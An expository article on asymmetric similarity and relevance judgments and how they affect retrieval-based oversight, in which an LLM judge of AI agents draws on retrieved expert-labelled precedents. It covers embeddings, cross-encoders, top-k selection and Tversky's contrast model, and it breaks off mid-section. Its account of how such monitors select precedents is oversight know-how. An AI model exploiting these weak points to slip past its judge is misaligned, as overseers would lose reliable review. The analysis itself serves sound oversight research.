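# Asymmetric relevance judgments in AI systems and their consequences for retrieval-based oversight

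## What it means for relevance to have a direction, and where oversight relies on it

Retrieval-based oversight means monitoring, moderating or reviewing an AI system with the help of stored cases or rules. A program looks up the ones that seem relevant to a new case, and the decision rests partly on them. The method depends on judgments about pairs, such as whether an old case is like the new one or whether a rule bears on an action. People sometimes judge a pair differently when the two items are exchanged, and there is some evidence that AI models do too.

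*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool of this kind. In *Workerville*, AI agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as email and databases, work on simulated office tasks. After each run, a second language model acts as judge. It reads the record and decides, for instance, whether the agent let protected information reach someone with no right to see it. Before the judge rules, a search program finds the three most similar runs among 241 earlier ones that human experts have reviewed, and copies them into the judge's instructions along with the experts' labels and reasons.

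Suppose an outside reviewer asks the agent about a confidential packet, and the agent replies with a general status update that leaves the packet out. Suppose the search then returns three runs, one of them a plain leak in which an agent emailed such a packet to a stranger. A search that started from the leak might not return the status update, because the bank may hold a dozen other leaks that are closer to it. Whatever the search returns, an overseer might learn a good deal from the leak about which status updates are acceptable, but very little from a harmless update about how to treat a leak.

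Other systems also use this design. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of AI systems that evaluate other AI systems, calls it "experience memory" and lists collections of past failures and critique templates among the things such judges keep and reuse.

### Relations with and without a direction

A relation is symmetric if it holds from B to A whenever it holds from A to B, as "is a sibling of" does. An asymmetric relation never holds both ways. If Ann is the mother of Beth, for example, Beth is not the mother of Ann. An antisymmetric relation can hold both ways only between a thing and itself. "Is part of" is an example if everything counts as a part of itself, since a chapter is part of a book but the book is not part of the chapter. Many ordinary relations are none of these. "Admires" is one, because Ann may admire Ben whether or not he admires her.

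Relevance seems most like admiration, which can be mutual but does not have to be. If one case is relevant to a second, we cannot infer that the second is relevant to the first, although it may be. Denying that relevance is symmetric therefore does not imply that it only runs one way.

Most judgments of likeness come in degrees, and the score for A with respect to B may differ from the score for B with respect to A. This difference is called directional asymmetry. Harispe, Ranwez and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology analysis*, give the example that people tend to find a portrait more like its sitter than the sitter like the portrait. In "the portrait is like the sitter", the portrait is the subject and the sitter is the referent, the thing the subject is compared to. An order effect, by contrast, is a change in judgment caused only by which item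 a person or model sees first, whatever role that item plays in the question.

Search engineers use "symmetric" and "asymmetric" in another sense, which causes a lot of confusion. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls a task symmetric when the two texts have similar length, structure and purpose, and asymmetric when, for example, a short query has to find a long passage. Sentence Transformers' *Semantic Search*, the guide to a software library for comparing texts, adds that in a symmetric task one could "potentially flip" the query and the stored entries. This describes the kind of text on each side. The score for two questions of equal length can still change when they swap places, and even if it stays the same, the flipped search can return a different list.

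### Similarity, association, entailment and relevance

Several relations go under the name of likeness, and they differ in how much direction one should expect of them.

Tea is similar to coffee but only related to a cup. Harispe and colleagues define relatedness, or association, as covering every link in meaning between two things, while similarity covers only what they share as members of a common kind, as tea and coffee are both drinks. A rough test for similarity is whether one thing can replace the other, as coffee can replace tea but a cup can't. In their mathematical treatment, Harispe and colleagues define a similarity function as symmetric, but they also say that there is no standard axiomatic definition of similarity. Symmetry is therefore part of the definition they chose, and the portrait example still fits that definition poorly.

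Entailment has a direction. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The agent emailed the payroll file to a supplier" entails "the agent emailed a file to someone", but the second does not entail the first. The Boolean model, an early model of document search, treated relevance as entailment. *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model represents a document as a set of terms and a query as a logical expression, and counts the document as relevant only if it implies the query. A document with the terms "email", "payroll" and "supplier" satisfies the query "email and payroll". If the two are swapped, a document with only the terms "email" and "payroll" does not satisfy the query "email and payroll and supplier".

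But relevance is broader than entailment, and it also differs from similarity. Google Cloud's *Choose an embeddings task type*, a guide for software developers, illustrates both points. "Why is the sky blue?" and "The scattering of sunlight causes the blue color" are not similar as statements, yet the second answers the first. A search on the claim "apples grow underground" might rightly return an article on apples that disproves it. On this understanding, a text is relevant if it helps with the question at hand. An overseer's question is how to decide the new case, and a precedent, a past case with a recorded decision, can help by contrast as well as by resemblance. The leak in the opening example may be useful because the status update differs from it on the one point that matters.

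### How programs score and fetch texts

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. An encoder, which is a trained neural network, turns each text into such a list (512 numbers long in *Workerville*), and training moves texts with related meanings towards similar lists. To compare two texts, a program treats each list as an arrow and measures how closely the two arrows point the same way. This is cosine similarity:

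cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The program multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products, and divides the total by the length of each arrow. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each arrow has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Swapping the lists doesn't change the products or the lengths, so the score is always the same in both directions.

That guarantee covers the two lists of numbers but not the texts behind them. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, contrast a "Siamese" design, in which both texts go through identical encoders, with a design that has one encoder for queries and another for documents, so that the first can specialize in short keyword searches and the second in long prose. With two encoders, every text has two possible embeddings. A search from A to B compares A's query embedding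 with B's document embedding. A search from B to A compares B's query embedding with A's document embedding. The two scores are therefore computed from four different lists, and nothing guarantees that they will be equal.

Some systems use two encoders mainly for speed, not to capture differences in meaning. *Benchmarking and Enabling Efficient Chinese Medical Retrieval via Asymmetric Encoders* (2026) pairs a small query encoder with a large document encoder, because a computer can prepare the document embeddings in advance but must encode the query while the user waits. The relevance score becomes directional as a side effect. A single encoder can also produce directional scores if it takes labels. With the models that Google Cloud describes, developers label each text as a search query or a stored document, and the model produces an embedding for that role. There is also a label for plain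 similarity between texts, but in *Embeddings*, the manual for its Gemini embedding models, Google advises developers not to use it for search.

Other scores have a direction in the formula itself. BM25, an older keyword formula still used for many first searches, corrects for the document's length but not the query's. ColBERT, a more recent method, keeps an embedding for each word or piece of a word. For each word in the query, it finds the closest word in the document, then adds up these best matches. If the query is "payroll leak" and the document is "supplier caused payroll leak", both query words match perfectly, for a total of 2. If the query and document are swapped, the same two words still match perfectly, and "supplier" and "caused" add partial matches of, say, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 2.5.

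A cross-encoder produces no separate embeddings at all. It takes in both texts as one sequence, with the query first, then a separator, then the document, so that each word of one text can affect how the network processes each word of the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the score as

s(q, d) = W · h + b

where h is the list of numbers that the network computes at a marker in front of the sequence, and W and b come from training. Exchange q and d and the network receives a different sequence, which in general gives a different h. Training might bring the two scores close together; nothing in the formula makes them equal. In return, as Shah and colleagues explain, a cross-encoder can pick up negation and exact matches that a single embedding often loses. For an overseer, "sent the file" and "did not send the file" had better not look alike.

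The drawback is the amount of computation, since the network has to run again for every pair. Large search systems therefore work in two stages, which Xu and colleagues call "retrieve-then-rerank". A fast method first searches the whole collection and returns the k highest-scoring items, a step called top-k retrieval. A slower, more accurate model then reorders them.

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, compares or labels texts. It may do the reordering or give the final verdict. Some judges resemble cross-encoders. For example, *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025) describes language models that read a query and a document together and assign the pair a relevance grade. Other judges follow written instructions and may also give reasons. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025), the forerunner of the *Workerville* judge,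 combines retrieval, reordering and judging. It first retrieves the stored cases whose overall content is closest to the new case by cosine similarity. It then reorders them by how well they match the new case in scenario, type of risk and agent behavior, and puts the best few into the judge's prompt, each with a worked line of reasoning.

### Three places where direction can enter

Whether a relevance score has a direction depends on how it is computed. A single encoder with no role labels, followed by cosine similarity, gives the same score when the query and document are swapped. Separate encoders, role labels, BM25, word-by-word matching and cross-encoders do not guarantee this.

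The rule that selects results can also make relevance directional, even when the score is symmetric. If the rule is "return everything that scores at least 0.8" and two cases meet that threshold, a search from either one returns the other. If the rule is "return the best three", this may not happen, because each case is compared with a different set of candidates. In the opening example, the leak is among the three cases nearest to the status update, but the leak may have three nearer cases of its own. *Workerville* uses the same encoder for new and stored runs, so its scores are symmetric, but it keeps the best three, so its retrieval may not be. The guard programs in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), which check an AI research assistant at each stage of its work, look for earlier cases using both a similarity threshold and a limit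 on the number of matches. The limit alone can make their retrieval asymmetric.

The wording of a prompt and the order of its items can also give a relevance judgment a direction. When a judge compares a new run with a retrieved leak, "is the new run like this leak?" makes the new run the subject, while "is this leak like the new run?" makes it the referent. Either item can appear first whichever question is asked, so there are four arrangements of role and position. A swap test asks a model the same question with the two items exchanged and compares the answers. It often changes role and position together, and then a difference between the answers could come from either.

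### Three views of the difference

One view is that similarity has a direction, so "North Korea is like China" and "China is like North Korea" are different claims and may deserve different answers. A rival view is that similarity is symmetric and the difference comes from the judging, for instance from the order of the items, the wording of the question or the greater familiarity of one item. A third view is that a judge should treat relevance as having a direction, whatever similarity turns out to be, because someone who decides a new case by an old one is asking a one-way question.

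The two accounts of similarity make different predictions. If similarity has a direction, a difference between the two directions should remain when an experimenter holds order, wording and familiarity fixed, but it should fade if biased judging produces it. Neither result would settle whether relevance ought to have a direction, because that depends on what an overseer wants precedents for, and someone could think similarity is perfectly symmetric and still want one-way relevance.

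They also disagree about how to treat a model that fails a swap test. Suppose it says yes when asked whether the status update is like the leak, but no when asked whether the leak is like the status update. If similarity is symmetric, at least one answer is wrong, and a consistency check is right to flag the pair. If similarity has a direction, both answers may be correct, and averaging them loses information. For someone who thinks relevance should be directional, whether the answers should match depends on the question. The answer to "Do these two records describe the same event?" should stay the same when the records are swapped, but the answer to "Does the decision in this old case settle the new one?" can change when the cases are swapped.

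## The view that similarity itself has a direction

The psychologist Amos Tversky made the best-known case that a judge can answer "is A like B?" and "is B like A?" differently without making a mistake. Most earlier theories of similarity were geometric. They represented objects as points in a space and used the distance between two points to measure how unlike the objects are, much as programs now do with embeddings. In *Features of Similarity*, Tversky (1977) argued that human judgments often break the rules that every distance must follow.

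### The metric axioms and Tversky's objections

If δ(a, b) is the distance from a to b, the rules, known as the metric axioms, are:

- Minimality: δ(a, b) ≥ δ(a, a) = 0. Nothing is closer to an object than the object itself, and that distance is zero for every object.
- Symmetry: δ(a, b) = δ(b, a).
- Triangle inequality: δ(a, b) + δ(b, c) ≥ δ(a, c). A detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.

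Minimality implies that all objects are equally similar to themselves. But when people judge whether two identical stimuli are the same, their accuracy varies with the stimulus, and in some recognition experiments they mistake an object for a particular other object more often than they identify it correctly. Tversky adapted an example from William James to challenge the triangle inequality. Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbors, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, yet Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. He granted that such cases don't strictly refute the axiom, because ratings have no fixed zero and a geometric theorist can make the inequality hold by adding a large enough constant to every distance.

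He was firmer about symmetry, which he called "apparently false". People say that an ellipse is like a circle and that a son resembles his father, but seldom the reverse. When people do use both directions, the meanings may differ: "a man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that trees have life histories.

### The contrast model

Tversky replaced points with sets of features. A feature can be a part, such as a mouth, a property, such as color, or something abstract, such as complexity. People know far more about most objects than they can use in one comparison, so they first select the features that matter for the task. If A is the set of features of object a, and B the set for object b, the contrast model gives the similarity of a to b as

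s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here A ∩ B contains the features that a and b share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures the salience of a set of features, meaning how much they stand out, which increases with intensity, familiarity and amount of information. The nonnegative weights θ, α and β set how much the shared features, the subject's own features and the referent's own features count, respectively.

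The formula follows from assumptions about how people rank pairs by similarity. The first is that only the three sets matter. The second is that similarity rises when two objects gain a common feature or lose a distinctive one. For example, a block letter E should be more similar to F than to I, because it shares more strokes with F. The third, independence, is that when one set stays fixed and the other two vary, the ranking of their combined effects doesn't depend on what the fixed set is. With two further technical assumptions, Tversky proved that some f and some weights reproduce the ranking. He meant the assumptions to describe how people judge, unlike the axioms of utility theory, which theorists propose as principles of rational behavior. Even a perfect fit to human judgments would therefore not show how an overseer ought to compare cases.

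Similarity has a direction in this model because the weights α and β can differ. Tversky's focusing hypothesis is that someone judging how similar a is to b concentrates on a, the subject, so the features that a has and b lacks count for more than the features that b has and a lacks (α > β). *Studies of Similarity*, by Tversky and Gati, gives the example of a toy train. The toy is quite similar to a real train, because a real train has most of the toy's features. A real train is less similar to the toy, because it has many features that the toy lacks, and these count for more when the real train is the subject. When the question is how similar the two trains are to each other, neither is the subject, so α and β should be equal.

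To find the size of the asymmetry, write out the score for the opposite direction:

s(b, a) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(B − A) − βf(A − B)

Subtracting this from s(a, b) cancels the common features and leaves

s(a, b) − s(b, a) = (α − β)[f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

The difference is zero if the weights are equal or if the two sets of distinctive features are equally salient. If α is greater than β, a is more similar to b than b is to a whenever b's distinctive features are more salient than a's.

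Suppose that North Korea (a) and China (b) share features with a total salience of 6, that North Korea's own features add up to 2 and China's to 7, and that θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. Then:

- North Korea to China: 6 − 0.6 × 2 − 0.2 × 7 = 3.4
- China to North Korea: 6 − 0.6 × 7 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.4

The gap of 2 equals (0.6 − 0.2) × (7 − 2), as in the derivation. The same reasoning would fit the swap test in which a model says the harmless status update is like the leak but not that the leak is like the status update. If the leak has more striking features of its own than the update does, the first comparison scores higher, and a single cutoff between the two scores produces both answers.

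Tversky also describes a ratio model, which produces the asymmetry without subtraction. It divides the salience of the common features by the sum of that salience and the weighted salience of the distinctive features. With α = 1 and β = 0, the score is the share of the subject's features that the referent also has. North Korea compared with China scores 6/8, or 0.75, and China compared with North Korea scores 6/13, or about 0.46.

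If the salience of a set is the sum of the saliences of its parts, the bracket in the derivation equals f(B) − f(A), the difference between the two objects' total saliences. The asymmetry then depends on how salient each object is by itself, not on anything particular to the pair. This makes the model easy to test, since researchers can measure each object's salience separately. It also allows another explanation of the asymmetry, in which similarity is symmetric and each item has its own bias.

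### Experiments with countries, letters and signals

For their main test, Tversky and Gati chose 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent than the other, such as the United States and Mexico, and confirmed their choices with a separate group of students. Another 69 students then chose which of two phrases they preferred to use for each pair. For example, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 preferred the reverse. In all 21 pairs, most students put the more prominent country second, as the referent.

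Two further groups of 77 students rated how similar the countries were on a scale from 1 to 20, with each group seeing the same pairs in opposite directions. Ratings averaged 0.42 points higher when the prominent country was the referent. A test on the individual students' scores gave t(153) = 2.99, p < .01, so if direction had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such studies. North Korea's similarity to China averaged about 14.2, while China's similarity to North Korea averaged 13.13. When new groups rated how different the countries were, the effect reversed, as the model predicts. They rated the prominent country as more different from the less prominent one than the other way round, by 0.63 points.

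The effect on ratings was statistically reliable but small, about 2 percent of the scale's range, and at least four pairs of countries differed in the direction opposite to the one predicted. Japan, for example, seemed more similar to the Philippines than the Philippines did to Japan. Later researchers have not always found the effect. The design also cannot separate grammatical role from reading order, because in "the degree to which Poland is similar to the USSR" the subject is also the country that the student reads first.

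An experiment with letters, which Tversky ran with Yoav Cohen, separates the effect of role from that of order. The researchers flashed two block letters in succession on a noisy screen, and 32 participants pressed a key to say whether they were identical. On each trial, one letter was the standard, which the participant knew in advance. Tversky treats the standard as the referent. In 19 of the pairs, one letter contained the other, as E contains F. Participants wrongly answered "same" in 17.1 percent of trials when the larger letter was the standard, and in 12.4 percent when the smaller one was. Order alone can't explain this difference, because the standard came first for half the participants and second for the other half. The result is probably better evidence for an effect of role than the country ratings, but it depends on treating the standard as the referent, and it concerns mistakes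 about shapes that people saw for about a thousandth of a second.

Tversky also reanalyzed a 1957 study in which 598 people heard pairs of Morse code signals and said whether they were the same. In 336 of 555 comparisons between signals of different lengths, "same" answers were more common when the shorter signal came first, and in 181 they were more common when the longer signal came first. But this experiment had no standard, so nothing marked either signal as the subject. Tversky inferred from the result itself that the first signal was the subject, and without this inference the finding is an order effect.

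### Reference points and informativeness

Around the same time, Eleanor Rosch argued that people organize categories around prototypes, such as a pure red or a round number, and understand other members by reference to them. As Tversky reports, she asked people to fill in sentences such as "___ is virtually ___", and they preferred "103 is virtually 100" to "100 is virtually 103". In a second task, she fixed one item at the center of a semicircular board and asked people to place another at a distance that matched how different the two seemed. They placed a pure red and an off-red closer together when the pure red was at the center than when the off-red was. The same happened with numbers and the angles of lines.

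Rosch attributed such results to the special role of prototypes, while Tversky attributed them to salience. His explanation also predicts an asymmetry between two items that are both far from the prototype, such as a slightly distorted square and a badly distorted one. But as Tversky noted, the two explanations become almost the same if one item can be more prototypical than another.

Bowdle and Gentner (1997) pose a sharper challenge in *Informativity and Asymmetry in Comparisons*. They accept that people prefer one direction of comparison but explain the preference without asymmetric similarity. They argue that people expect a statement to be informative and expect familiar information to come before new information. In "Saddam Hussein is similar to Adolf Hitler", Hussein is the topic, and listeners can apply to him what they know about Hitler. The reversed sentence tells most listeners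 less. On this account, people should choose as referent the item whose facts form the more coherent system of causes and explanations, because it can fill more gaps in what listeners know about the other.

Bowdle and Gentner tested this with pairs of short stories, one coherent and one with its logic damaged. In one coherent story, a monk spills his food, is dismayed because he thinks waste is a sin, and begins to fast. In the damaged version, he is dismayed because the porridge was his favorite, which leaves the fast unexplained. The 48 students clearly preferred to say that the damaged story was similar to the coherent one, rather than the reverse. In a later experiment, coherence predicted the preferred direction, but the amount of distinctive features did not. People also drew more inferences from comparisons in that direction and found them more informative. On this account, an old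 case with an expert's reasons attached makes a good referent for a new, unexplained one, whether or not the similarity between them has a direction.

Bowdle and Medin (2001), in *Reference-point Reasoning and Comparison Asymmetries*, tested two explanations for why people prefer "North Korea is similar to China" to the reverse. On the usual reading of the contrast model, people prefer this wording because it gives the higher similarity, so they should also prefer "China is different from North Korea", which gives the larger difference. If they simply want the better-known item as a reference point, they should prefer China in second place both times. Forty students compared the two directions for 32 pairs, such as a zebra and a horse, on a six-point scale with a midpoint of 3.5, where higher numbers meant a preference for putting the better-known item second. The average was 4.77 for "similar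 to" and 4.03 for "different from", so the preference did not reverse.

This weakens the 66-to-3 vote on North Korea as evidence about similarity, since people seem to prefer such wordings even when the sentence is about difference. The ratings are harder to dismiss. In a second experiment, Bowdle and Medin found an average similarity of 11.02 out of 20 when the better-known item was the referent and 9.84 when the order was reversed. They propose that thinking about a zebra in terms of a horse makes one's idea of the zebra more horse-like. In the contrast model, the features stay fixed and only the attention given to them shifts.

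They also asked how similar the two animals were to each other. If that neutral question merely evened out the weights, its rating should fall between the other two. It was 11.42, close to the higher one, as if people had chosen the horse as the reference point. The results only weakly supported a further prediction, that asymmetries should be larger for similarity than for difference. The gaps were 1.18 points for similarity and 0.68 for difference, and statistical tests did not clearly separate them.

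Order can have a comparable effect when the question has no subject or referent. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, showed people two pairs of words, one after the other, and asked how similar the two relationships were. Ratings averaged 4.76 out of 7 when "angry : smile" came before "exhausted : run", but only 2.36 in the opposite order. The researchers suggest that the first pair determines which relationship people look for. People who see "angry : smile" first may think that anger makes people unwilling to smile, much as exhaustion makes them unwilling to run. People who see "exhausted : run" first may think that running causes exhaustion, and they find no match because smiling does not cause anger. Ratings changed significantly with order in 77 of 500 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance. A score that is equal in both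 directions cannot reproduce such a change. However, this is strictly an order effect rather than a directional asymmetry, so it does not show that similarity itself has a direction.

### Word association and what models learned of it

Psychologists also find direction when participants aren't asked about similarity. In a word-association test, participants hear or read a cue word and reply with the first word that comes to mind. Tversky's example is that "leopard" evokes "tiger" more often than "tiger" evokes "leopard". Similarly, "canary" probably evokes "bird" far more often than "bird" evokes "canary", because "bird" can also evoke dozens of other species and words like "nest" and "fly".

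Zhang, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?*, measure this with a log ratio:

LAR(a; b) = log P(b|a) − log P(a|b)

P(b|a) is the share of people who reply b when the cue is a. Suppose 50 of 100 people answer "bird" to "canary" and 5 of 100 answer "canary" to "bird". The ratio of the two shares is 10, and its natural logarithm is about 2.3. A logarithm of zero means the association is equally strong both ways, and swapping the words changes only the sign. In three large collections of human replies, Zhang and colleagues found that people were much more likely to answer a member with its category than a category with its member, while opposites were close to balanced.

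But a lopsided ratio can arise even when similarity is the same in both directions. If a set of texts has "canary" in 10 paragraphs, "bird" in 100, and both words in 5, then half the "canary" paragraphs mention birds, while only a twentieth of the "bird" paragraphs mention canaries. The ratio is again 10, although both fractions count the same 5 shared paragraphs. They differ only because "bird" is more common. Human replies may not follow this arithmetic exactly, but common words do come to mind more easily.

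Tversky knew of this explanation and did not reject it, but he added another. A person given the cue "leopard" may in effect be answering "what is a leopard like?", which makes the cue the subject of the comparison. He also cited an experiment in which people chose a similar dot pattern from a fixed set, so they did not have to think of the answer themselves. They usually chose well-formed patterns as matches for poorly formed ones, not the reverse.

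Zhang and colleagues then tested whether language models of the time had learned the human asymmetries. For models with one fixed embedding per word, they took the dot product of the two words' embeddings, divided it by the length of the cue's embedding, and converted the results into probabilities that add up to 1 over all possible replies to that cue. The dot product is the same in both directions, but the later steps depend on the cue, so P(b|a) and P(a|b) can differ. For BERT, a 2018 language model that computes a new embedding for a word in each context, they took Wikipedia paragraphs containing both words, hid one, and averaged the probability BERT gave to the hidden word.

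They then used rank correlation to compare each model's log ratios with the human ones on about 30,000 word pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model ordered the pairs as people did, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

| Model | Embeddings per word | Correlation with human asymmetry |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | One | 0.05 |
| fastText | One | 0.15 |
| word2vec with separate context embeddings | Two, one for each role | 0.27 |
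| GloVe | One | 0.41 |
| BERT-base | New in each context | 0.42 |
| BERT-large | New in each context | 0.49 |

Giving each word a second embedding for its other role raised word2vec's score from 0.05 to 0.27, which fits the idea that separate query and document encoders can capture direction. But GloVe did well without a second embedding, so this is not the only way to capture direction. The human collections agreed with one another only at 0.59 to 0.68 on the largest class of pairs, which sets a rough ceiling for the models.

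These models are long out of date, and they were not asked to judge similarity in either direction. The results show that ordinary text contains a good deal of information about the direction of associations. They also suggest that this direction is separate from similarity. On MEN, a standard set of human ratings of word pairs, BERT-large reached a correlation of only 0.07, while word2vec, the weakest model on asymmetry, reached 0.74.

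### Attempts to build direction into models

Engineers could not easily put the contrast model inside a neural network, because training works by small adjustments and membership in a set is all or nothing. *Tversky Neural Networks* (Doumbouya, Jurafsky and Manning, 2025) introduced a workable substitute for set membership. Its network learns feature vectors, which are lists of numbers like embeddings. It multiplies an object's embedding by a feature's vector, number by number, and adds up the results. The object has the feature if the total is positive, and a larger total means it has the feature more strongly.

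Suppose the totals for three features are 2, 1 and −1 for object a, and 1, −2 and 3 for object b. Both objects have the first feature. One of the rules that Doumbouya and colleagues tried multiplies its two strengths, which gives 2 × 1 = 2. Only a has the second feature, with strength 1, and only b has the third, with strength 3. With the weights from the North Korea example, the similarity of a to b is 2 − 0.6 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.8, and the similarity of b to a is 2 − 0.6 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 0. In the actual network, training sets both the weights and the features.

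Doumbouya and colleagues tested the design on ordinary machine-learning tasks. They replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and trained the model to recognize bird species. Accuracy rose from 36.0 to 44.9 percent when they trained only the new layer, but just from 83.6 to 83.7 percent when they trained the whole pretrained network. They also rebuilt parts of GPT-2, an early language model, and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. One version trained from scratch cut perplexity from 136.0 to 125.9 with about a third fewer parameters. In one setup that started from pretrained weights, the original GPT-2 had slightly lower perplexity, at 19.99 against 20.46.

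In a trained bird classifier, α ended up larger than β, so the features peculiar to the photograph counted for more than those peculiar to the learned prototype of the species. This fits the focusing hypothesis if the photograph is the subject. But the gains in accuracy do not show that direction helped, because the new layer can also learn patterns that the old one can't, and in the image tests it had more parameters. Doumbouya and colleagues also did not compare the network's similarity scores with human ratings, so the phrase "psychologically plausible" in their subtitle rests on the formula's origin and on the learned weights and features.

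Another proposal gets direction from a third text. Albayrakoglu (2026), in *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)*, starts from a problem with several sources. If two ethical theories both use words like "harm" and "fairness", and so does a law, each theory will look similar to the law, and the scores will not show what either contributed by itself. His remedy is to remove the words that the two sources share before comparing one of them with the target. For a target T, a reference source R and a second source C, each treated as a set of words, the score is

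SCS(T, R | C) = |T ∩ (R − C)| / √(|R − C| × |T − (R ∩ C)|)

where the vertical bars around a set count its words. The top line counts the words that the target shares with R but not with C. The bottom line adjusts for the sizes of the two reduced sets, as cosine similarity does.

Albayrakoglu uses letters in place of words to prove that exchanging R and C can change the score. Let one source be {a, b, c}, the other {c, d}, and the target {a, b, d}. Removing the shared c from the first source leaves {a, b}, which matches two letters of the target and scores 2/√6, or about 0.82. Removing it from the second leaves {d}, which matches one letter and scores 1/√3, or about 0.58. The cosine is still symmetric, and the scores differ because exchanging R and C changes which sets are compared.

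This asymmetry differs from Tversky's because the theorem exchanges two sources that compete to explain one target, whereas a swap test exchanges the two things being compared. The measure might suit a reviewer who has found two similar precedents and wants to know what each one adds, and Albayrakoglu lists analyzing legal precedents among its possible uses. He has defined the measure, proved its properties and illustrated them on invented sets of letters, but has not yet tried it on real documents. He expects it to need texts of at least several hundred words, and since it counts only matching words, it would miss a precedent that describes the same conduct in different terms.

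## The view that similarity is symmetric and the judging is biased

Tversky's critics mostly accepted that people answer "is A like B?" and "is B like A?" differently, but argued that similarity itself can still be symmetric because the answers also depend on other things. These may include how many other items lie near A and B, how readily people give a particular response, or the grammar of the question.

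### Distance plus density

Carol Krumhansl kept the geometric picture in *Concerning the Applicability of Geometric Models to Similarity Data* (1978), but added a correction for crowding. Corter (1987), in *Similarity, Confusability, and the Density Hypothesis*, writes her distance-density model as

d′(x, y) = d(x, y) + αD(x) + βD(y)

Here d(x, y) is the ordinary symmetric distance, and d′(x, y) is how different x seems from y. D(x) measures the density around x, for instance as the number of other items within a certain radius. The idea is that people make finer distinctions in crowded regions, so items there seem further apart. If the question draws attention to x, α is larger than β.

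Suppose the distance between x and y is 5, x has four near neighbors and y has one, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2. The dissimilarity of x to y is 5 + 2 + 0.2 = 7.2, while that of y to x is 5 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 6.3. The model can explain why China seems less similar to North Korea than North Korea does to China only if China has the more crowded neighborhood.

Krumhansl supported the model by reanalyzing old data, including the Morse code confusions that Tversky also used. Pairs of signals with large asymmetries also tended to differ in density. But density correlates with other properties. In one data set on digits, its correlation with the number of shared features was 0.77, so either could have produced the result.

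Corter, a doctoral student of Tversky's, therefore varied density directly. In his first experiment, 51 students rated the similarity of ellipses. Everyone saw the same nine ellipses, plus three near-copies of one of them. Half the students saw near-copies of one ellipse, and the rest saw near-copies of another. If density matters, an ellipse with three near-copies should seem less similar to the other eight. It did not, and the small difference Corter found was in the opposite direction. Experiments with drawn faces and letter-like figures gave the same result, as did two in which people judged whether two briefly flashed figures were identical.

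Only the sixth experiment showed an effect. People saw a letter for a fraction of a second and said which of six it was. The density around a letter changed how often they gave it as a wrong answer. Corter concluded that density affects the choice among possible answers but not similarity. This counts against Krumhansl's explanation of similarity ratings, though it supports the broader idea that asymmetric answers can come from the response stage. A search that picks three stored cases out of hundreds also involves choosing among candidates, so it may resemble the sixth experiment more than the first.

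### A symmetric core with a bias for each item

Eric Holman gave this idea a general form in *Monotonic Models for Asymmetric Proximities* (1979). Johannesson (1997), in *Modelling Asymmetric Similarity with Prominence*, states it as

p(i, j) = F[s(i, j) + r(i) + c(j)]

The left side is the observed closeness of i to j, such as a rating or a rate of confusion. The core, s(i, j), is symmetric. The term r(i) is the bias of item i in the first role, and c(j) is the bias of item j in the second. F, which can be any increasing function, turns the total into a response. Krumhansl's model has this structure, with distance as the core and the two density terms as biases.

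Robert Nosofsky reviewed the model in *Stimulus Bias, Asymmetric Similarity, and Classification* (1991). He showed that asymmetries in many data sets reflect properties of individual items and pointed out that Tversky's model is closely related to Holman's. He also described cases that item biases cannot explain.

Kornbrot (1978) used payoffs to encourage listeners to underestimate how loud sounds were. This bias should make people mistake a loud sound for a softer one more often than the reverse, even though the payoffs don't change the sounds. When Johannesson reanalyzed some of these data, a purely symmetric model had an average error of 12.24, and a model with item biases had an average error of 0.17.

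Johannesson's version gives each item a single number, its prominence, and multiplies the symmetric core by the ratio of j's prominence to i's. Taking logarithms turns this into a special case of Holman's formula. He asked six people to rate all 72 ordered pairs of nine countries. Averaging the two directions of each pair gave an error of 0.154, and the prominence model reduced this to 0.043. For each person, the model used only eight free numbers to describe 36 differences between directions, since only the ratios of the nine prominences matter.

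That is encouraging for the bias view, but the comparison gives the prominence model an advantage because it has more free parameters than the average, and a plain average is not the symmetric score that minimizes this kind of error. Johannesson also hid some of the ratings and had the models predict them. For the country ratings, the models with biases matched or beat the average's best result only when about 15 or fewer of the 72 ratings were missing.

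### The contrast model in the same form

The two views are closer than they look. In Tversky's contrast model, the similarity of a to b is θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A). Suppose that f is additive, so the salience of a set is the sum of the saliences of its parts. The features that only a has are then all of a's features minus the shared ones:

f(A − B) = f(A) − f(A ∩ B)

The same holds for b. Putting both into the model gives

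s(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − α[f(A) − f(A ∩ B)] − β[f(B) − f(A ∩ B)]

and collecting the shared features gives

s(a, b) = (θ + α + β)f(A ∩ B) − αf(A) − βf(B)

The first term is the same in both directions, and each of the other two depends on one item and its role. This is Holman's formula with r(a) = −αf(A), c(b) = −βf(B), and an F that leaves the total unchanged.

The earlier example gave North Korea and China shared features with a salience of 6, and total saliences of 8 and 13. With θ = 1, α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the symmetric term is 1.8 × 6 = 10.8. Then:

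- North Korea to China: 10.8 − 0.6 × 8 − 0.2 × 13 = 3.4
- China to North Korea: 10.8 − 0.6 × 13 − 0.2 × 8 = 1.4

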